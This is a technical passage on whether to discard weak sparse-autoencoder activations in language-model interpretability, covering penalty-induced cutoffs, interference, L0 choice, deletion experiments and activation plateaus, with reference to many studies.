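If the concept is rare, ordinary text should produce about as many false activations as text without the concept. About 20% of the activations above 0.5 are then false, compared with 70% of those between 0.1 and 0.5. A cutoff of 0.5 would remove 700 false activations but also 300 of the 1,100 genuine ones. False-discovery-rate rules make a similar comparison, but with an assumed noise distribution instead of a measured one. The comparison depends on an accurate test for the concept. With the flawed DNA test described earlier, many correct activations would have counted as noise.

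The next step is to try a wide range of cutoffs, including zero, and measure what matters for the job, such as missed cases and false alarms for a monitor, or the increase in loss for an SAE that replaces part of the model. A result that hardly changes over the range can safely be reported with any of these cutoffs, but one that changes sharply near the chosen cutoff needs an explanation.

The analyst should then test whether the deleted values predict anything. Marks and colleagues ran a similar test by removing a circuit from a model and running the rest. Removing only a few nodes eliminated the model's performance on the task, so the parts outside the circuit couldn't do the task alone. To test a cutoff, one can train a simple classifier to detect a concept or behaviour using only the values below the cutoff. If the classifier gets 70% right on new texts, but only 50% when trained on shuffled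 labels, the deleted values contain information about that concept or behaviour.

The information in weak activations may duplicate what the strong activations already provide. To find out, the analyst can train one classifier on the kept values and another on all of them. If both are right 95% of the time, the cutoff removes little that matters for this question. The analyst should test the deleted values as a group, since latents that can substitute for each other look useless when tested one at a time. The test texts should also include fine distinctions such as "Mary" and "Martha", because an average over ordinary text would hide errors on them.

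The analyst should choose the cutoff on one set of texts, measure performance on another, and report results at several cutoffs. Readers can then see whether a conclusion depends on the cutoff, as they can with Elimadi's five faithfulness targets.

### When nobody knows the question in advance

Selecting by effect requires an output to measure, but investigators in an open-ended audit are looking for anything unusual about a model and may not know which output matters. Carlson faces a similar problem and decides against keeping only the latents that predict a known outcome. Such a filter limits what researchers can discover and gives them another choice that can influence the result. It may also remove concepts that an experiment strongly affects but that explain little of the overall variation.

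Attribution graphs also leave out latents that are inactive because others suppress them. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, latents for known people and facts suppress the latents that make the model decline to answer. To explain why the model invents an answer, an analyst needs to know why the latents for declining were inactive. Ameisen and colleagues can add suppressed latents to a graph, but only if someone already suspects they matter.

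Advocates of selection by effect can partly answer the objection. An analyst can choose an output without knowing which concepts affect it. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish professors from nurses on data in which gender predicted profession perfectly. A person then inspected the latents in its circuit and switched off those that seemed irrelevant to profession. Accuracy on balanced data rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, and nobody needed to know beforehand that gender was the problem. The same researchers also grouped a model's predictions automatically into thousands of behaviours and found a circuit for each.

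Another answer is to measure effects on a very general output. Olmo and colleagues use the loss on ordinary text. Wang and colleagues amplify one latent at a time after the neutral words "From my experience," and measure how much the model's confidence in its next token changes. Choosing the latents with the largest changes raised the average steering score on Gemma 2 2B from 0.133 to 0.328, on a scale from 0 to 2. But a latent that matters only in conversations about money may have no effect after those words. Averages over ordinary text can also miss rare effects. An activation that raises the loss by 2 on one token in a million adds only 0.000002 to the average, so a ranking by average effect would put it near the bottom.

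For an open-ended audit, it therefore makes sense to store the activations first and rank them by effect once the auditors have a specific question. Storing the 1,000 strongest latents per token instead of 100 takes about ten times the space. The extra values have to come from the pre-activations or from an SAE with a low cutoff, because an ordinary SAE's output doesn't contain them.

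## Does denoising theory apply to learned dictionaries?

Denoising theory applies only partly to SAEs. Training an SAE can produce soft or hard thresholding, as in the theory, but the cutoff comes from a penalty the developer chose rather than a measured noise level. The theory also assumes the directions are already known, whereas an SAE learns its directions and its cutoff together. A value below the cutoff may therefore be signal.

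### Cutoffs from penalties

Suppose the latents' directions have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. The squared reconstruction error then splits into a separate term (z − a)² for each latent, where a is the pre-activation and z is the value the SAE reports. With an L1 penalty, the best z minimizes

(z − a)² + λ|z|

For positive z, the slope of this expression is 2(z − a) + λ, which is zero at z = a − λ/2. If a is less than λ/2, the best choice is z = 0. This is soft thresholding with a cutoff of λ/2.

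An L0 penalty instead adds λ to the loss for each nonzero value, whatever its size. This results in hard thresholding at √λ, the threshold a JumpReLU SAE learns in the simplest case.

| Pre-activation | L1, λ = 0.25 (cutoff 0.125) | L0, λ = 0.25 (cutoff 0.5) | L1, λ = 1 (cutoff 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1.875 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.475 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 0.4 | 0.275 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

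At the same λ, the L1 penalty keeps the 0.4 and the L0 penalty deletes it. To delete it with an L1 penalty, the developer has to raise λ, which also shrinks the strong values. With λ = 1, the 2.0 shrinks to 1.5.

A similar rule holds for whole activation vectors. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations* (Dorrell, 2026) studies the best possible dictionary under an L1 penalty. In the notation used here, a vector closer than λ/2 to that dictionary's constant decoder vector activates no latents. The penalty alone causes this, so it happens whether the small difference is noise or a real feature.

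Inferring a noise level from λ requires a further assumption. Suppose the noise is normal with standard deviation σ, and genuine values follow a Laplace distribution with scale b, which has a sharp peak at zero and exponential tails. The most probable true value then minimizes the L1 expression with λ = 2σ²/b. An analyst who knows only λ can't work out how noisy the activations are, because a λ of 0.25 is right both for σ = 0.25 with b = 0.5 and for σ = 0.5 with b = 2.

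The simple formulas also assume perpendicular directions. Suppose two latents have a dot product of 0.6 and true strengths of 1 and 0.6. With an L0 penalty of 0.25, the cutoff for perpendicular directions is 0.5, so the weaker latent should be kept. But if the SAE deletes it, the other latent can partly compensate by rising from 1 to 1.36, which reduces the squared error from 0.36 to 0.23. That is less than the penalty, so the best solution deletes the weaker latent and overstates the stronger one. The right cutoff for a latent therefore depends on which other latents are active, which a fixed threshold can't take into account.

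### Treating interference as noise

A model's activation vector contains no measurement noise in the usual sense, because running the model twice on the same text gives the same vector, apart from rounding. The nearest equivalent is interference, and one could calculate its size if the features' directions were random.

Take a vector with 4,096 dimensions, as in Qwen3-8B, and suppose that 50 features are active at strength 1. The dot product of two random directions averages zero and has a standard deviation of 1/√4,096, or about 0.016. A latent unrelated to any of the 50 features adds up 50 such overlaps, so its spurious response has a standard deviation of

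√(50/4,096) ≈ 0.11

The sum is close to normally distributed, so the universal threshold applies. For a dictionary of 65,536 latents, the threshold is 4.7 standard deviations, or about 0.52, which is roughly the size of the largest spurious response on a token. Only about one token in twelve would have a spurious response above it.

This cutoff is principled, but it also deletes weak features. A real feature at 0.3 passes it only if interference adds at least 0.22, which occurs about 2% of the time. Lowering the cutoff to 0.3 would keep half of such features but also let through more than 200 false activations per token, compared with 50 real features. In this example, no cutoff works well for an analyst who looks only at the size of each pre-activation.

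The noise level also varies between tokens. In this model, it equals the length of the activation vector divided by √4,096. If one of the 50 features rises from 1 to 8, the standard deviation rises from 0.11 to 0.17 and the universal threshold from 0.52 to 0.78, so a cutoff suited to one token is too low for another. The theory requires a known noise level. If directions were random, the analyst could calculate it from the vector's length and set the cutoff in proportion.

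*Autoencoders Learn Generative Linear Models* (Nguyen, Wong and Hegde, 2019) proves that a simple cutoff works if every active feature has a strength of at least some minimum m. For an autoencoder that uses the same directions for encoding and decoding, a hard cutoff at m/2 then identifies exactly which features are active, with high probability. In the example above, m is 1, so the cutoff would be 0.5, almost the same as the universal threshold.

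The proof requires that the learned directions are already close to the true ones, that the true directions are nearly perpendicular, that few features are active at once, that their strengths are independent, and that any additional noise is small and normally distributed. For weak activations, the crucial assumption is the minimum strength. If genuine features can be as weak as 0.3, the cutoff falls to 0.15, and in the example more than 5,000 false activations would pass it on every token. The theorem's guarantee depends on assuming a gap between "absent" and "present", but Bricken and colleagues' Arabic-script latent had no clean gap.

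Interference also differs from ordinary noise because an analyst who knows its source can subtract it. In the earlier example, a bridge feature causes a response of 0.8 along the harbour direction, and an analyst who has identified the bridge feature can subtract the 0.8 and see that nothing is left. If the analyst knows which 50 directions are active, solving for all 50 strengths together recovers each one exactly, including a feature at 0.3. An SAE's encoder can't do this because it computes every pre-activation in a single step. Slower sparse-coding algorithms revise their estimates repeatedly, and Dorrell notes that they can close the gap between an SAE and the ideal dictionary. Some weak values that look too noisy to recover in an SAE may therefore be recoverable with a better encoder.

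### Why real interference has a pattern

A trained model probably gives related concepts related directions, so the convenient assumption that directions are random is unlikely to hold. Related concepts also tend to appear in the same texts. Both tendencies make interference far less like independent noise.

Suppose the harbour direction has a dot product of 0.1 with each of ten shipping features, and a text about shipping activates all ten at strength 1. The overlaps all have the same sign, so the harbour latent responds at 1.0 whenever these features occur together, well above the "principled" cutoff of 0.52. If the signs were random, the overlaps would partly cancel out and the typical response would be about 0.3.

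The standard deviation would not reveal this. If such texts supply 1% of all tokens and the response is zero elsewhere, its standard deviation is about 0.1. Normal noise with that standard deviation would exceed 0.52 less than once in a million tokens, but this response exceeds it on one token in a hundred. The universal threshold relies on the far tail of the distribution, where this difference occurs.

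Donoho's oracle inequality allows correlated noise, but not noise that depends on the true values. Interference violates this condition because it comes directly from the true values of other features. Ten weak activations on the same shipping text are also much weaker evidence than ten independent measurements, because their interference comes from shared sources.

It is also unclear whether the harbour latent's response is a mistake, since a text full of ships, cargo and docks is related to harbours. In the statistical model, the response is a true value of zero plus an error, but when concepts are related, there may be no clear line between a feature's weak presence and interference from its neighbours.

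### The cutoff changes the dictionary

An SAE's directions depend on how many active latents the developer allows, whereas a wavelet transform's directions stay the same whatever cutoff a statistician chooses. SAE training looks for the directions that give the lowest error with the allowed number of active latents, and if that number is too low, the directions with the lowest error are wrong.

For example, suppose features A and B are perpendicular and have strength 1 when active. B is present on half of the tokens that contain A, and the SAE may use only one latent on each of those tokens. If that latent points exactly along A, the squared error is 0 when B is absent and 1 when it is present, for an average of 0.5. Tilting the latent about 32 degrees towards B reduces the average error to 0.19, so training favours the tilt. When B occurs without A, the tilted latent has a pre-activation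 of 0.53, whereas a latent pointing exactly along A would have zero. The limit on active latents has therefore created the kind of false weak response that a cutoff is supposed to remove.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, demonstrated this effect in artificial data with known features. One experiment used five perpendicular features, each active 40% of the time, so the correct L0 was 2. The first feature tended to occur with each of the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five correctly. They then started an SAE at the correct solution but set its L0 to 1.8, and training moved it away from that solution. The latents for the other four features each picked up a component of the first. When they made the features negatively correlated, the latents picked up a negative component instead. In a language model, as they put it, a latent for French poetry might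 contain a meaningless negative component of Harry Potter.

A larger experiment used 50 features and a correct L0 of 11. Many latents were still correct with an L0 of 18, but all were distorted with an L0 of 5. At an L0 of 5, the SAE had a squared error of 2.73, while a dictionary of the 50 true directions had an error of 4.88. A researcher who judged SAEs by reconstruction error at a given sparsity would therefore reject the true dictionary. This is a serious problem for applying denoising theory, which uses squared error to measure how close an estimate is to the truth.

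No one knows the correct L0 for a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for indirect signs. Most latents should be unrelated to a randomly chosen token. The token's activation vector should therefore have almost no component along their directions, unless those directions mix in other features. The researchers trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B at a range of L0 values, and found that these unwanted components rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. Performance at detecting known concepts from a few latents, measured on more than 100 tests, also peaked near an L0 of 200.

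Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100. If an L0 of 200 is roughly right, these SAEs omit some weak activations and have distorted directions. An analyst can't repair the directions by lowering the threshold after training. Raising the threshold of a finished SAE may delete real activations, but it doesn't change the directions. The case against a strict cutoff is therefore stronger during training than afterwards.

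The figure of 200 comes from a few layers of two fairly small models, and there may be no single correct value. At an L0 of 750 in one Gemma layer, some latents seemed cleaner than at 200 while others seemed more mixed. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that the limit was too high for some latents and too low for others. JumpReLU SAEs, which have a separate threshold for each latent, performed much better than BatchTopK SAEs at high L0. In the artificial data, their L0 stayed near the correct value over a wide range of penalties. These results support letting thresholds differ between latents, but they don't show that any particular activation below a threshold is noise.

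Even with an ideal L0, an SAE may not learn the concepts a person would expect. One condition Dorrell derives for the best dictionary under an L1 penalty is that no latent can be active only when another one is. Every labrador is a dog, so separate "dog" and "labrador" latents that behave as their names suggest would violate this condition. Training instead tends towards absorption, where the "dog" latent is zero on text about labradors, although the model may represent "dog" strongly there. In denoising theory, each coefficient has a true value whatever the estimator, but the correct value of the "dog" latent depends on which other latents the dictionary contains.

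Dorrell's conditions also allow real features to remain in the SAE remainder. A feature that varies freely while each latent is off can stay out of the dictionary permanently, and a larger penalty λ makes this easier. The maximum overlap allowed between the missing feature's direction and a latent's direction is proportional to λ and inversely proportional to the feature's strength. Halving a feature's strength doubles the overlap allowed, so weak features are the easiest to omit, even without noise.

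### Genuine variation in many small pieces

The penalty can also delete something large if it is spread across many small values. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, analyse a simplified model of the text a language model produces when it reasons step by step. Such text often combines a stable cue, such as the word "wait", with variation in how the reasoning is phrased and organized. They represent the cue by one direction and spread the variation evenly over many others. All these directions are perpendicular to one another. The SAE already has the right directions, so any loss must come from the penalty.

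Suppose the cue has strength 1 and the variation has an average total squared size of 1, so the two contribute equally to the vector. With an L1 penalty of λ = 0.25, the cutoff is 0.125. The cue shrinks to 0.875 and keeps 77% of its squared size. How much of the variation survives depends on the number of directions.

| Directions sharing the variation | Typical size in each | Share of squared size kept |
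|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 82% |
| 25 | 0.2 | 33% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 8% |
| 400 | 0.05 | 0.2% |

With 400 directions, fully representing the variation would reduce the squared error by 1 but add a penalty of about 4. Representing the cue gives the same reduction but adds a penalty of only 0.25. Ma and colleagues prove that the share of spread-out variation that survives falls exponentially as the number of directions grows, and they give a similar result for TopK.

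The model in this example has no noise, so every deleted value is real. A statistician who saw 400 values with a typical size of 0.05 might reasonably take them for noise. That inference works in wavelet denoising because the signals of interest are known to concentrate in a few coefficients, but we have no comparable guarantee for the concepts in a language model.

Ma and colleagues then tested, in 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, latents that earlier methods would have picked out as "reasoning features" because they are much more active on reasoning text than on other text. Between 45% and 90% of these latents became active when the researchers inserted a few associated words into text that contained no reasoning. For the rest, a language model wrote non-reasoning texts that activated them and paraphrases of reasoning texts that didn't. No latent reliably tracked reasoning through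 all the tests.

We would expect this if SAEs keep cues and lose spread-out variation, but it doesn't prove that a cutoff removed a reasoning signal. The selection method favours any latent that responds to words common in reasoning text, regardless of what the SAE deletes. Reasoning also may not correspond to a set of linear directions. The researchers describe their model as motivation for the tests, and it is best read as showing that a signal can be large in total and still fall below the cutoff everywhere.

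### High scores from random models

An analyst who can't calculate the noise level might instead treat activations as signal when people or language models can explain them. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) tests whether such explanations show that a model has learned anything.

They trained TopK SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of these models with random weights. In the most thorough version, they randomized all the weights, including the token embeddings. They scored 100 latents per SAE with the kind of explanation test that Quirke and colleagues used. In many settings, latents from the random models scored close to those from the trained models, especially among the larger models. In a control condition, they replaced each token's embedding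 in the trained model with fresh random numbers, and the scores fell to about chance.

A random network can do this well because its output still depends on its input. The word "harbour" always enters as the same vector, and random layers may preserve enough of it for a latent to respond to that word alone. Such a latent is easy to explain, but the explanation describes the text, not anything the model learned.

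The spread of each latent's activation over different tokens did distinguish trained models from random ones. It increased in later layers of trained models, which suggests more abstract latents, but stayed low in random models.

These results weaken arguments from interpretability both for and against thresholding. Weak activations that are readable, as in Paulo and Belrose's intruder tests, could still reflect simple properties of the text. A cutoff that raises the average score may do so by favouring latents for single words. An analyst who chooses a cutoff by its score should therefore calculate the same score on a randomized copy of the model. The gain over that baseline is more informative than the score, although it still doesn't show whether the model uses the activations.

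### When the scale of activations changes

An analyst who sets a fixed cutoff also assumes that the noise level won't change. Suppose a latent's pre-activations on unrelated text are normally distributed around zero with standard deviation s. The chance that one exceeds a cutoff θ is Φ(−θ/s), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With θ = 0.5 and s = 0.2, the latent fires on 0.6% of tokens. If s grows by a quarter, to 0.25, the latent fires on 2.3%. In a dictionary of 16,384 such latents, L0 would rise from about 100 to about 370, even though no feature had become more common.

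Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, make a similar calculation to explain how an old SAE could become less sparse when a model changes. They trained Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B for five generations on text that the previous generation had written, and trained matching copies on human text for comparison. Relative to their performance on the copies, the original SAEs reconstructed the self-trained models' activations increasingly badly and became less sparse. The effect was largest in a late layer of Gemma and small in an early one.

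Gupte and colleagues point out that larger activations can't be the whole explanation. If every direction's variance grows by the same amount, the best directions for a linear autoencoder stay the same. Yet training the SAEs further on the new activations removed most of the gap in reconstruction and much of the gap in sparsity, so the directions had probably changed too. Rescaling the vectors or choosing a new cutoff would correct only the change in scale. TopK avoids a sudden rise in L0 because it always keeps k latents, but it doesn't detect when those latents no longer fit the model.

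A cutoff that removes false positives on the training text may remove correct activations, or let through many false ones, on other kinds of text, because a latent can respond to different things in each. Dorrell tested 14 million pairs of latents, from an SAE trained on one layer of GPT-2 Small with English web text, against a condition that an optimal dictionary must meet. No pair failed on similar web text or on English Wikipedia, but some failed on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. One latent responded to islands and beaches in web text but to nested indentation in code.

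### Reading neurons directly

In late 2026, several researchers argued for studying a model's neurons instead of an SAE's latents. These neurons are the hidden units of the MLP blocks, the parts of each layer that process each token separately. If neurons are already understandable, much of the case for SAEs weakens, and the view that small activations are interference between overlapping features might weaken too.

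The best-known argument appeared in October, when Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* contended that researchers had misread the early evidence for superposition. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and estimates that about 90% of these halves in Qwen3-32B have one main job and roughly another 7% have two related jobs. The estimate depends on how many weak activations one includes, but Cammarata finds that these mostly add related content. For example, a neuron for Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats and Trump's associates, and one for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

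Other researchers have reached compatible results. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) that neurons describe a model's computations about as sparsely as SAE latents do. Shone and Dunlap studied what neurons add to the model's output in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Anthropic, 2026), and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B helps the model write "John" both for the password cracker John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The texts that activate it seem unrelated, but its effect on the output is the same. Some weak activations that don't fit a latent's label could have a similar explanation, since most labels describe only the input.

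The interference calculation no longer applies in its original form to neurons, because each neuron is a separate coordinate. Neurons are therefore perpendicular by construction, and reading one neuron's value doesn't pick up another's. But most SAEs describe the residual stream, where the outputs of many neurons overlap. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects features to share space in the residual stream but not among neurons, arguing that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference and that compression is needed much more in the residual stream. If Linsefors is right, the return to neurons changes little for residual-stream SAEs, but it does suggest that weak values in the MLP blocks aren't mainly interference.

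Weak neuron activations can still be largely dispensable. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that uses only some of its MLP blocks on each token. Setting the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the selected blocks to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Denoising theory tends to combine an activation's accuracy with its effect on the model's output, but this result and Cammarata's examples separate the two. A weak activation on a steam engine may accurately indicate related content and still have little effect on the next token.

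The share of neurons that a model can do without also varies. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed 37.9% of its neurons on each token and the largest needed 21.5%, but the largest has so many more neurons that it still needed about twenty times as many in total.

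## What a cutoff does to reconstruction and model behaviour

To test whether a model needs weak activations, researchers delete them, run the model on what remains, and measure how much worse it predicts.

### Deleting the lowest activations

Riggs and Brinkmann (2024), in the forum post *Improving SAE's by Sqrt()-ing L1 & Removing Lowest Activating Features*, removed weak activations from a ReLU SAE with an L1 penalty. The SAE was trained on the layer 3 residual stream of Pythia-70M-deduped, a language model with 70 million parameters. They had noticed that weak activations were hard to interpret. One latent fired mostly on apostrophes, but its weak activations included a huge number of unrelated tokens. Similarly, if 20 latents were active on a single token, the strongest five or so made sense, and the other 15 made less and less sense as their activations got weaker.

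They tried four ways of choosing what to delete:

- the k weakest activations on each token
- activations below some share of the latent's own maximum, such as 10%
- the lowest part of each latent's activations, such as the bottom 10%
- all activations below one global cutoff, such as 0.1

The global cutoff worked best, although some latents' activations are on average ten times as large as others'. A likely reason is that deleting an activation of size z adds about z² to the squared error if the directions are perpendicular and have length 1. The 10% rule would delete an activation of 3 from a latent that can reach 40, which adds 9. It would keep an activation of 0.15 from a latent that never exceeds 1, although deleting it would add only about 0.02. A global cutoff first deletes the activations whose removal adds the least error. This reasoning applies to prediction loss only if larger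 contributions also tend to affect the model's predictions more.

Riggs and Brinkmann could halve L0 with the global cutoff, but this raised the loss by about 0.08 on top of the increase the SAE already caused. That typically lowers the probability of the correct next token by about 8%.

Riggs and Brinkmann also tested whether weak activations only model noise in the activation vector. If so, deleting them should raise the reconstruction error but leave the prediction loss unchanged. Both rose, and they concluded that weak activations matter similarly for reconstruction and prediction.

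This shows that not all the deleted values were noise, but most of them could have been, because a useful minority would be enough to raise the loss. The experiment may also overstate how much the deletion raises the loss, because the L1 penalty had already made the remaining activations too small. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) kept an L1-trained SAE's choice of active latents and readjusted only their strengths. The strengths rose by nearly a quarter on average, and the reconstruction improved greatly. Riggs and Brinkmann didn't readjust the surviving values after a deletion. Doing so might have recovered part of the 0.08. Shrinkage also means their cutoff removed larger values than it appears to. In the earlier example of an L1 penalty with λ = 0.25, a reported value of 0.1 would come from a pre-activation of 0.225.

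### A penalty that targets small values

The same post describes SAEs that Lucia Quirke trained with a penalty on the square root of each activation instead of the activation itself. The slope of the penalty determines how hard training pushes an activation down. For an activation f, the slope is always 1 under the L1 penalty, but under the square root penalty it is 1/(2√f), which is 5 at f = 0.01 and 0.25 at f = 4. The square root penalty therefore pushes harder than L1 on activations below 0.25 and more gently on those above.

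The median activation rose from 0.28 to 0.43, and the SAEs needed fewer active latents for the same prediction loss, except below an L0 of about 15. The length of the reconstructed vector improved most strikingly, though its direction and squared error improved too. Reduced shrinkage may therefore explain part of the gain. Taking the square root twice made the results worse.

These results come from one layer of a very small model. The loss was also unusually high, around 5 instead of 3.5, because most of the test passages began in the middle of a document, where this model predicts poorly. The 0.08 increase in loss is weak evidence of how much the loss would rise in a model a thousand times larger.

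### Cutting other SAEs after training

Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment directly on a larger model, but several later studies changed the number of active latents in a trained SAE. Gao and colleagues replaced the nonlinearity of trained SAEs with TopK at a different k, or with a fixed threshold. For ReLU SAEs, training with a light L1 penalty and applying a cutoff afterwards sometimes gave a better reconstruction than training with a heavier penalty to the same L0, which makes sense because a heavier penalty also shrinks the strong values. A cutoff can therefore be a good way to reach a given L0, even if lowering L0 that far makes reconstruction worse.

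In their TopK SAEs, each latent added in order of strength improved the reconstruction up to the k used in training, so even the weakest kept values contributed. Adding a few latents beyond k still helped slightly, but adding more than that made the reconstruction substantially worse, with a milder effect on prediction loss. This is a problem for anyone hoping to recover weak signals by lowering the cutoff of a trained SAE, because the SAE never learned to use those values and adding them all back can make the reconstruction worse.

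*Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* (Balagansky, Aksenov and colleagues, 2025) tested the same kind of cut on Gemma 2 2B. TopK and BatchTopK SAEs with a k of 128 reconstructed worse when cut to 32 or 64 than SAEs trained at those levels. More latents also became "almost dead", firing less than once in 100,000 tokens. The cut removed nearly all of their activations, so an analyst would lose those latents entirely.

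The researchers avoided much of this damage by training one SAE to minimize the average error of its reconstructions from the strongest latent alone, the strongest two, and so on up to 128. It matched or beat separately trained SAEs at each of these levels. The damage from deleting weak latents therefore depends partly on whether training concentrated the important information in the strongest ones.

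Keeping more weak activations can make latents less stable when a text is reworded. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, paraphrased texts and checked whether the same latents stayed active in TopK SAEs for GPT-2. Raising k from 32 to 128 improved reconstruction, but for latents active on 0.5% to 5% of activation vectors, the chance of staying active after a paraphrase fell from 64.5% to 49.7%. Activations closest to the cutoff disappeared 94% of the time, compared with 0.6% for those farthest from it.

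The hard cutoff may itself cause some of the unreliability that someone could reasonably cite as grounds for discarding such values. It may have done so for the latents that vanished between "shovel" and "yellow shovel". With a k of 128 and the widest dictionary, the last value kept and the first value removed differed by less than 0.01 on 54% of the examples. The contribution of these values to the reconstruction may be much more stable than the list of active latents.

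### Why reconstruction error and behaviour can part

Squared error weights deviations equally in every direction, but their effect on the model depends heavily on direction. An SAE can therefore learn many latents for variation the model never uses.

Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, measured how much this matters by changing the SAE's training objective. Their end-to-end SAEs minimize the KL divergence between the model's original predictions and its predictions with the SAE inserted, instead of learning to match the activation vector. A second version also has to match the activations of later layers. The table compares three SAEs for layer 6 of GPT-2 Small with similar loss increases.

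| Training target | L0 | Latents in use | Loss increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation vector | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| Predictions | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| Predictions and later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The SAE trained on predictions needed fewer than half as many active latents as the ordinary one, so much of what an ordinary SAE represents is evidently not needed to predict text. This supports discarding some of it, but not necessarily the smallest activations, because Braun and colleagues trained new dictionaries and did not apply a size cutoff to an existing one.

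However, the SAE trained only on predictions reconstructed the activations of every later layer much worse, so the model may have reached similar predictions through different computations. Its latents also varied greatly between random initializations. The version also trained to match later layers largely avoided both problems. A low loss increase is therefore not enough to explain how the model normally computes an answer.

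The loss can stay low even when the predictions change a lot. Suppose the original model gives the correct token a probability of 50%, a second token 40% and a third 10%. After a cutoff, the second and third swap places. The loss is the same, because it depends only on the correct token, but the KL divergence is 0.42. *ScopeSAE* (2026) reports an SAE with which the model predicted the next token better than it did with its own activations. The SAE's reconstruction error was nearly twice that of a TopK SAE, and its KL divergence was more than four times as high. *ScopeSAE* treats the improved prediction as a success of the method. But for an analyst who wants a faithful account of the original model, a replacement that changes its predictions this much is a poor one, even if the new predictions are better.

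### Are an SAE's errors worse than random ones?

In 2024, Wes Gurnee reported that replacing GPT-2 Small's activation vectors with SAE reconstructions changed the model's predictions much more than replacing them with random vectors equally far from the originals. If SAE errors are unusually harmful for their size, squared error understates how much a cutoff affects the model's behaviour.

Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, found that this comparison had understated the harm random errors do. Real activations vary a lot in some directions and very little in others, but Gurnee's random errors were equally likely to point in any direction, so they fell mostly along directions in which activations vary little. Lee and Heimersheim instead used the difference between two randomly generated vectors with the same variances and correlations as real activations.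 These errors were generally about as harmful as the SAE's, with almost no difference in layer 6, though a gap remained in some other layers.

SAE errors are therefore harmful, though not unusually so. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied them on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*. A linear function of the activation vector predicted 70% to 95% of the token-to-token variation in error size, and larger SAEs mostly did poorly on the same texts as smaller ones. They also split the error into a part that a linear function could predict and a part that it could not, and each part raised the prediction loss roughly in proportion to its size. An analyst therefore can't assume that a large part of the error is harmless, or that its effects are spread evenly over all texts.

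### Small changes that barely affect the output

The best evidence for discarding weak activations may come from experiments that don't use a cutoff. When researchers push an activation vector a short distance in some direction, the model's output hardly changes, but beyond a certain distance it changes much faster. The region where the output hardly changes is called an activation plateau. If deleting a weak activation moves the vector by less than the width of the plateau, the model should behave almost as before.

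Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, rotated the activation vector at an early layer towards a chosen direction, without changing its length, and measured how far the vector near the end of the model moved. In models from six families, they found plateaus, where small rotations had little effect on the later vector. They suggest that the model may be correcting errors. A model that computes with overlapping features has to suppress interference, and ignoring small disturbances is one way to do it.

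The suppression was weaker where a real concept might be involved. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim built directions for concepts such as wealth and gender from pairs of contrasting prompts. Relative to the model's sensitivity to each direction alone, an equal mixture of two concept directions needed a slightly larger push to leave the plateau. Random directions showed no such difference. A mixture of small errors thus seems to disrupt the model less than an error along a single concept, which is the kind of error that deleting a genuine latent causes. The researchers acknowledge that plateaus may instead reflect a general robustness unrelated to correcting interference.

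Plateau experiments mostly add something to an activation vector, whereas a cutoff removes part of what the model computed, and the two may not be equivalent. Lee and Heimersheim found that changes that partly subtracted the original activation affected GPT-2 Small more than changes of equal length that didn't. They connect this with an earlier observation that removing a feature has a much greater effect than doubling it.

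The effect of a deletion also depends on the activations it starts from. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) describes regions where small changes have minimal effects on the output, separated by boundaries where a small change can alter it significantly. The boundaries became sharper with more training and in larger models. A deletion that is harmless for most texts could therefore matter a great deal for a text whose activations lie close to a boundary.

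An SAE reconstruction may also lack a plateau, a surrounding region where small changes barely affect the model's output. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) combined SAE latents into artificial activation vectors with realistic statistics, and these vectors lacked the plateaus found around real ones. The study doesn't settle whether individual latents have a level below which the output doesn't respond. If someone measured such a level, it would justify a cutoff far better than a sparsity target does.

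### How small values add up

Even if each deleted activation is too small to matter, the model experiences the loss of all of them together. Take the token with 20 active latents, and suppose the weakest 15 each have an activation of 0.2. If their directions are perpendicular and have length 1, deleting all 15 moves the vector by

√(15 × 0.2²) ≈ 0.77

If the directions are identical, the contributions add directly, and the vector moves by 15 × 0.2 = 3.0. Real latents usually lie in between.

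| Dot product between each pair of directions | Distance moved | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.77 | 0.6 |
| 0.1 | 1.20 | 1.4 |
| 0.3 | 1.77 | 3.1 |
| 1 | 3.00 | 9.0 |

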